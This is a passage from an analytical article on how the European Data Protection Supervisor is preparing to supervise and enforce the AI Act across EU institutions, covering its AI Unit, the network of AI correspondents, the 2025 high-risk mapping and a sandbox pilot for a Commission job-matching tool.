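The EDPS set up its AI Unit to exercise all of its powers under the Act, so the same unit both assesses systems and polices them. In the Compass, the EDPS promises procedures and, "when required", functional separation between these two roles. It also plans a transparent process for certification decisions and appeals. The unit has only about ten people, so it will be hard to keep those who assess a system separate from those who later inspect it. Both groups would also answer to the same Supervisor and belong to the secretariat that Cervera Navas runs. At a minimum, the EDPS could bar anyone who worked on a system's certificate from investigating that system.

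Under Article 74(9), the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for every EU institution, apparently including itself. It is unlikely to inspect or fine itself over its own AI as strictly as it would another body, and internal reorganisation cannot solve this problem. The Ombudsman can investigate maladministration and the Court of Justice can review the EDPS's decisions, but neither carries out routine technical checks. The EDPS could invite a national authority to inspect its AI systems, although the Act does not require it to.

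## What he asks of the EU institutions

Most of the EDPS's powers under the AI Act apply once an AI system is ready or already in use. In his May 2024 post, Cervera Navas asked the EU institutions to act earlier. He asked them to do six things: know when not to use an AI tool, govern AI jointly, sort systems by risk, share checklists, make suppliers show that they comply, and budget for managing the risks. The Act requires parts of this for high-risk systems, but for other systems he was mostly asking for more than the law requires.

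On 14 May 2024, eight days before publishing the plan, he presented it to the secretaries-general of the other institutions at a meeting he had called. They run their administrations day to day, so they can appoint people and set up procedures without waiting for the law to require it. They told him they were already creating AI boards, task forces and focus groups. He concluded that a permanent network should reinforce these groups.

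### Knowing when not to use AI

Cervera Navas wrote that developers and users "need to know the boundaries of these tools". The Act sets some of those boundaries by banning certain uses and requiring an institution to suspend a high-risk system that appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. It also bars institutions from using a high-risk system that should be in the EU's public register but isn't.

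For ordinary tools, the Act only requires institutions to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. It does not specify whether a translator may paste a confidential draft into a public chatbot. Other rules may forbid this, but someone has to explain them to the translator.

The EDPS noted in its annual report for 2025, which Wiewiórowski presented to Parliament, that staff had used tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for work, sometimes without authorisation. In *Managing Shadow AI’s Hidden Data Breach Risk*, Wiewiórowski warned that unapproved chatbots, coding assistants and note-taking bots can cause data breaches and disruptions that nobody notices.

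An approved alternative may work better than a prohibition alone. The Commission has its own generative AI tool, GPT@EC. Thirty EDPS users were to get early access in 2025, and in December the Commission extended access to all EDPS staff. The EDPS was still working on the same request two years after Cervera Navas's post. Schröter reported in May 2026 that the Supervisor next wanted to steer institutions towards using AI properly and only where it suits the task.

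### Correspondents from several professions

Cervera Navas wanted each institution's AI work to draw on more than lawyers, data protection specialists and engineers. He proposed a network of "AI correspondents" that would also include experts in human rights, ethics, intellectual property and risk management.

The Act does not require correspondents. In the EDPS's description of the role, which Parisini presented in April 2025, they advise colleagues, help with risk and fundamental rights assessments, and act as the link to the EDPS. They do not take over data protection officers' legal duties.

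The institutions have met this request most visibly. After a preparatory meeting in September 2024, the network held its first official meeting on 27 January 2025. More than a hundred representatives attended the second on 7 October, in Brussels or online, according to the EDPS's *Blog*. In May 2026 Cervera Navas put the membership at one hundred. The meetings have also become more practical. At the third, on 10 February 2026, members worked through a case study on human oversight and bias in recruitment, according to the EDPS's *Newsletter (118)* (2026).

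It is less clear whether the network has the mix of professions he wanted. The EDPS describes the members' backgrounds only as "technical, legal, etc." The network also has 100 members for about 80 institutions, little more than one each. If the largest institutions send several people, most of the others can have only one, rather than a lawyer, an engineer and an ethicist. The network as a whole would then have a mix of professions, but its members within each institution, where people decide whether to buy a tool, would not.

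Correspondents also lack the legal protection of data protection officers. In January 2026 the EDPS adopted binding rules on the consent an institution needs to dismiss such an officer early. The AI Act gives no equivalent safeguard to a correspondent who reports an awkward finding about their employer.

### Sorting systems by risk

Cervera Navas asked the institutions to identify, assess and categorise the risks of their AI tools, but to stay pragmatic. "If everything is deemed high risk, there will be paralysis in our actions," he wrote. He added that failing to address real risks would also have serious consequences.

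This is of limited use as advice on legal classification because the Act fixes the categories, and an institution cannot choose a lower one to save work. The exemption for systems that only do a minor task in a high-risk area leaves some room for judgement, but it never applies to a system that profiles people.

He gave no example of paralysis, and the later evidence is mixed. The EDPS found in 2025 that many of the institutions' systems were being piloted or developed, which suggests that fear of the rules had not stopped them from experimenting. But it also found that they "often face difficulties when defining an AI system as high-risk", according to *The EDPS report reveals what most organizations already suspect*, a blog post by Velatir, which sells software for tracking AI use. The EDPS also stressed that high-risk systems are not prohibited. An institution that confuses "high-risk"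 with "prohibited" could abandon a useful tool for no legal reason.

The warning makes more sense as advice about where to focus effort, and "our actions" includes the EDPS's own. Its AI Unit is too small to examine a translation tool as closely as a border-control system. In the Compass, the EDPS likewise promises to tailor its supervision to the concrete risks of each system.

A tool that counts as minimal risk under the AI Act may still need a data protection impact assessment, because data protection law has a separate test of high risk, based on how the processing of personal data could affect people.

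### Shared checklists and proof from suppliers

He also suggested "checklists, guidelines and instructions common to all EU institutions". The Act does not require the institutions to produce these together, but it allows the EDPS to give them guidance.

The EDPS issued guidance on AI risk management in November 2025, with checklists for developing and buying systems. Mondaq's *EDPS issues comprehensive AI risk management guidance for EU institutions* notes that it did so as data protection authority, not as market surveillance authority. In June 2026 Cervera Navas reported that the EDPS had published another checklist, on human intervention in automated systems, and would update the guidance that summer. These documents help with the AI Act where it overlaps with data protection law, but an institution could complete the 2025 checklists and still not meet the Act's product safety requirements.

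His request about suppliers is closer to what the Act already requires. He wrote that the obligation for outside providers to demonstrate compliance "should be a given". The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and give users instructions. But they have to show most of the documentation only to the authorities, not to customers. Providers of minimal-risk tools have almost nothing to demonstrate. An institution that wants more evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

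The institutions mostly buy their AI tools. A small agency has little influence over a large software firm, but 80 institutions asking for the same terms would have more. Parisini's presentation listed joint procurement and standard supplier terms among the tasks the network could support. This could be one of the network's most valuable functions, because a contract can require proof from a supplier well before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

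### The 10 percent comparison

Cervera Navas wrote that, by common consent, cybersecurity accounts for 10 percent of organisations' IT investment. He asked for "similar calculations and estimations" for AI risk management and compliance but did not propose a percentage.

He cited no source for the 10% figure. The closest official basis appears to be Regulation 2023/2841, on cybersecurity in the EU institutions, whose recitals mention a long-term target of about 10% of the IT budget. If that is his source, the figure is a target and doesn't show what institutions actually spend.

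The comparison is also imperfect. Almost any connected system needs protection from attack, so a percentage of all IT spending is a reasonable starting point for a cybersecurity budget. The cost of complying with the AI Act depends much more on what a system does. An agency might spend €1 million on a writing assistant for its staff and €50,000 on software that sorts CVs. A flat 10% would set aside €100,000 for the assistant and €5,000 for the CV software, although the CV software needs far more compliance work.

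The Act sets no such budget, but it does require institutions to give the people who oversee high-risk systems the training and support they need, which costs money. His underlying advice to estimate these costs before buying a tool is therefore sound, but the estimate should start from the system's risks, not its price.

### The letter and the 2025 mapping

The EDPS first had to find out what the institutions were using, so it sent them a formal letter before the first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that the letter asked the institutions to check whether any of their practices were prohibited, immediately stop any that were, and report back. In his presentation, Parisini attributes what seems to be the same letter to the Secretary-General and says it also asked for an informal overview of high-risk systems.

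The institutions reported no prohibited practices, which is reassuring but weak evidence that there were none. Wiewiórowski did not say how many institutions had replied, and each had assessed itself. The Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. An institution could have reported no prohibited practices because it had misread a ban or did not know what its staff were using.

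A broader survey, again voluntary, followed with the help of the correspondents. The EDPS published the results on 4 December 2025 in its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025), which it called preliminary. One aim of the survey was to encourage institutions to draw up early inventories of their AI, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*.

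In the Compass, the EDPS reports that the survey identified more than one hundred AI systems, including some still under development. The EDPS was looking for potential high-risk systems, so the total is not a count of confirmed high-risk systems. High-risk uses were concentrated in security and justice and in recruitment, and generative AI had become a dominant technology. In later discussions, institutions told the EDPS that they were also exploring agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little human direction.

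In his Europe Day post, Cervera Navas said the mapping covers systems "currently used", which leaves out planned ones. Planned systems matter because institutions can change them more cheaply before they go into service.

The EDPS could compare what EU agencies report with research from outside the institutions. For example, *Automating authority*, a study by the civil liberties group Statewatch, covers facial recognition at Europol, the EU's police agency, and automated dialect recognition for asylum applicants at the EU Asylum Agency.

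### The job-matching pilot

The EDPS is also testing a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where an institution can develop and try out an AI system with the regulator's guidance. It launched the pilot at the network's October 2025 meeting. Cervera Navas dated the launch to 2026, but he may have been thinking of when work on the chosen project began.

That project is a job-matching application developed by the European Commission. He expected it to have a "wide and significant impact" on candidates for jobs in the EU administration. The EDPS's selection criteria favour systems that are risky, relevant to many institutions and likely to produce lessons that others can reuse. The application fits these criteria well, partly because every institution recruits.

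Annex III of the Act lists AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. A system that learns from past hiring decisions can repeat their biases across thousands of applications, and a rejected candidate may never know why. Cervera Navas did not explain how the Commission's system works, but matching people to jobs normally involves profiling them, so the exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply.

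Because the Commission developed the application, it is the provider and has the heavier duties. The digital rights group Access Now lists data governance, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security among the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission can assess its own compliance, since recruitment tools do not need a certificate from the EDPS. The table applies Cervera Navas's requests to the project.

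| His request | What the Act demands | What the request would add |
|---|---|---|
| Know when not to use AI | Human oversight; suspension if the tool appears to endanger candidates' rights | Clear rules on which decisions recruiters must make themselves |
| Joint governance | Trained overseers and a fundamental rights impact assessment | Specialists in ethics and other fields during development |
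| Sorting by risk | High-risk treatment, unless an exemption applies | More effort on the functions that most affect candidates |
| Shared checklists | Nothing specific | A checklist that other institutions can reuse |
| Proof from suppliers | Technical documentation from the Commission; written agreements with suppliers of components | Very little |
| A budget for risk | No set amount | An estimate of compliance costs at the start |

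The high-risk duties in the middle column start only in December 2027. If the application enters service before then, the transition for older systems could give the Commission until August 2030 to comply. The pilot could therefore benefit candidates years before the law does, if the Commission follows the EDPS's advice.

The pilot is not yet a full sandbox under Article 57 of the Act, where the law protects participants from fines if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. The EDPS may set one up but does not have to. Wiewiórowski told members of Parliament that the pilot would show whether the EDPS could offer a proper sandbox "with its current technical and human capabilities", and expected an answer within months. The EDPS does not appear to have published an answer, and none of the recent posts listed on its *Blog* in early December 2026 reports any results.

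### Cooperation and enforcement

The letter, the mapping and the pilot all depend on the institutions being willing to take part. Velatir argues that such surveys miss tools that employees adopt on their own, and that many users cannot tell which tools the Act covers. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the EDPS's own warnings about unauthorised tools support its argument.

Some AI use is even harder for an institution to see. In October 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to be more transparent and accountable about how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funding (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). These experts are not Commission staff, so an inventory of the Commission's own systems could easily miss the tools they use.

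The EDPS replies that early cooperation helps it prepare for enforcement. Wiewiórowski called the letter part of a "soft approach to enforcement". He said the mapping had shown where supervision was most needed, and that study visits to Europol and the border agency Frontex had helped the EDPS prepare to supervise them. In the Compass, the EDPS adds that correspondents can give early warning of new risks. Correspondents are more likely to do so if they do not expect every question to lead to an investigation.

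It also had few alternatives at first, because it dates its enforcement powers under the Act from August 2026.

The EDPS has shown in its data protection work that it can be stricter. It has reprimanded both Frontex and EPSO, the office that runs recruitment competitions for the EU institutions. The Frontex case followed an October 2022 audit of how the agency used information from interviews with people intercepted at the border. The EDPS examined the agency's practice directly instead of relying on a questionnaire, and its AI supervision still needs checks of this kind.

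No formal AI Act investigation, order or fine by the EDPS had become public by early December 2026. The EDPS may have opened an investigation without announcing it, and four months is a short time. In March 2026 it still had to establish its procedures for complaints, audits and fines.

The Commission's AI Office moved faster in its own field. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EDPS could do something similar and remain cooperative, by formally asking the institutions to confirm their 2025 answers and inspecting a few of them. It would also need to ask about the ninth ban, on certain AI-made sexual images, which took effect only in December 2026.
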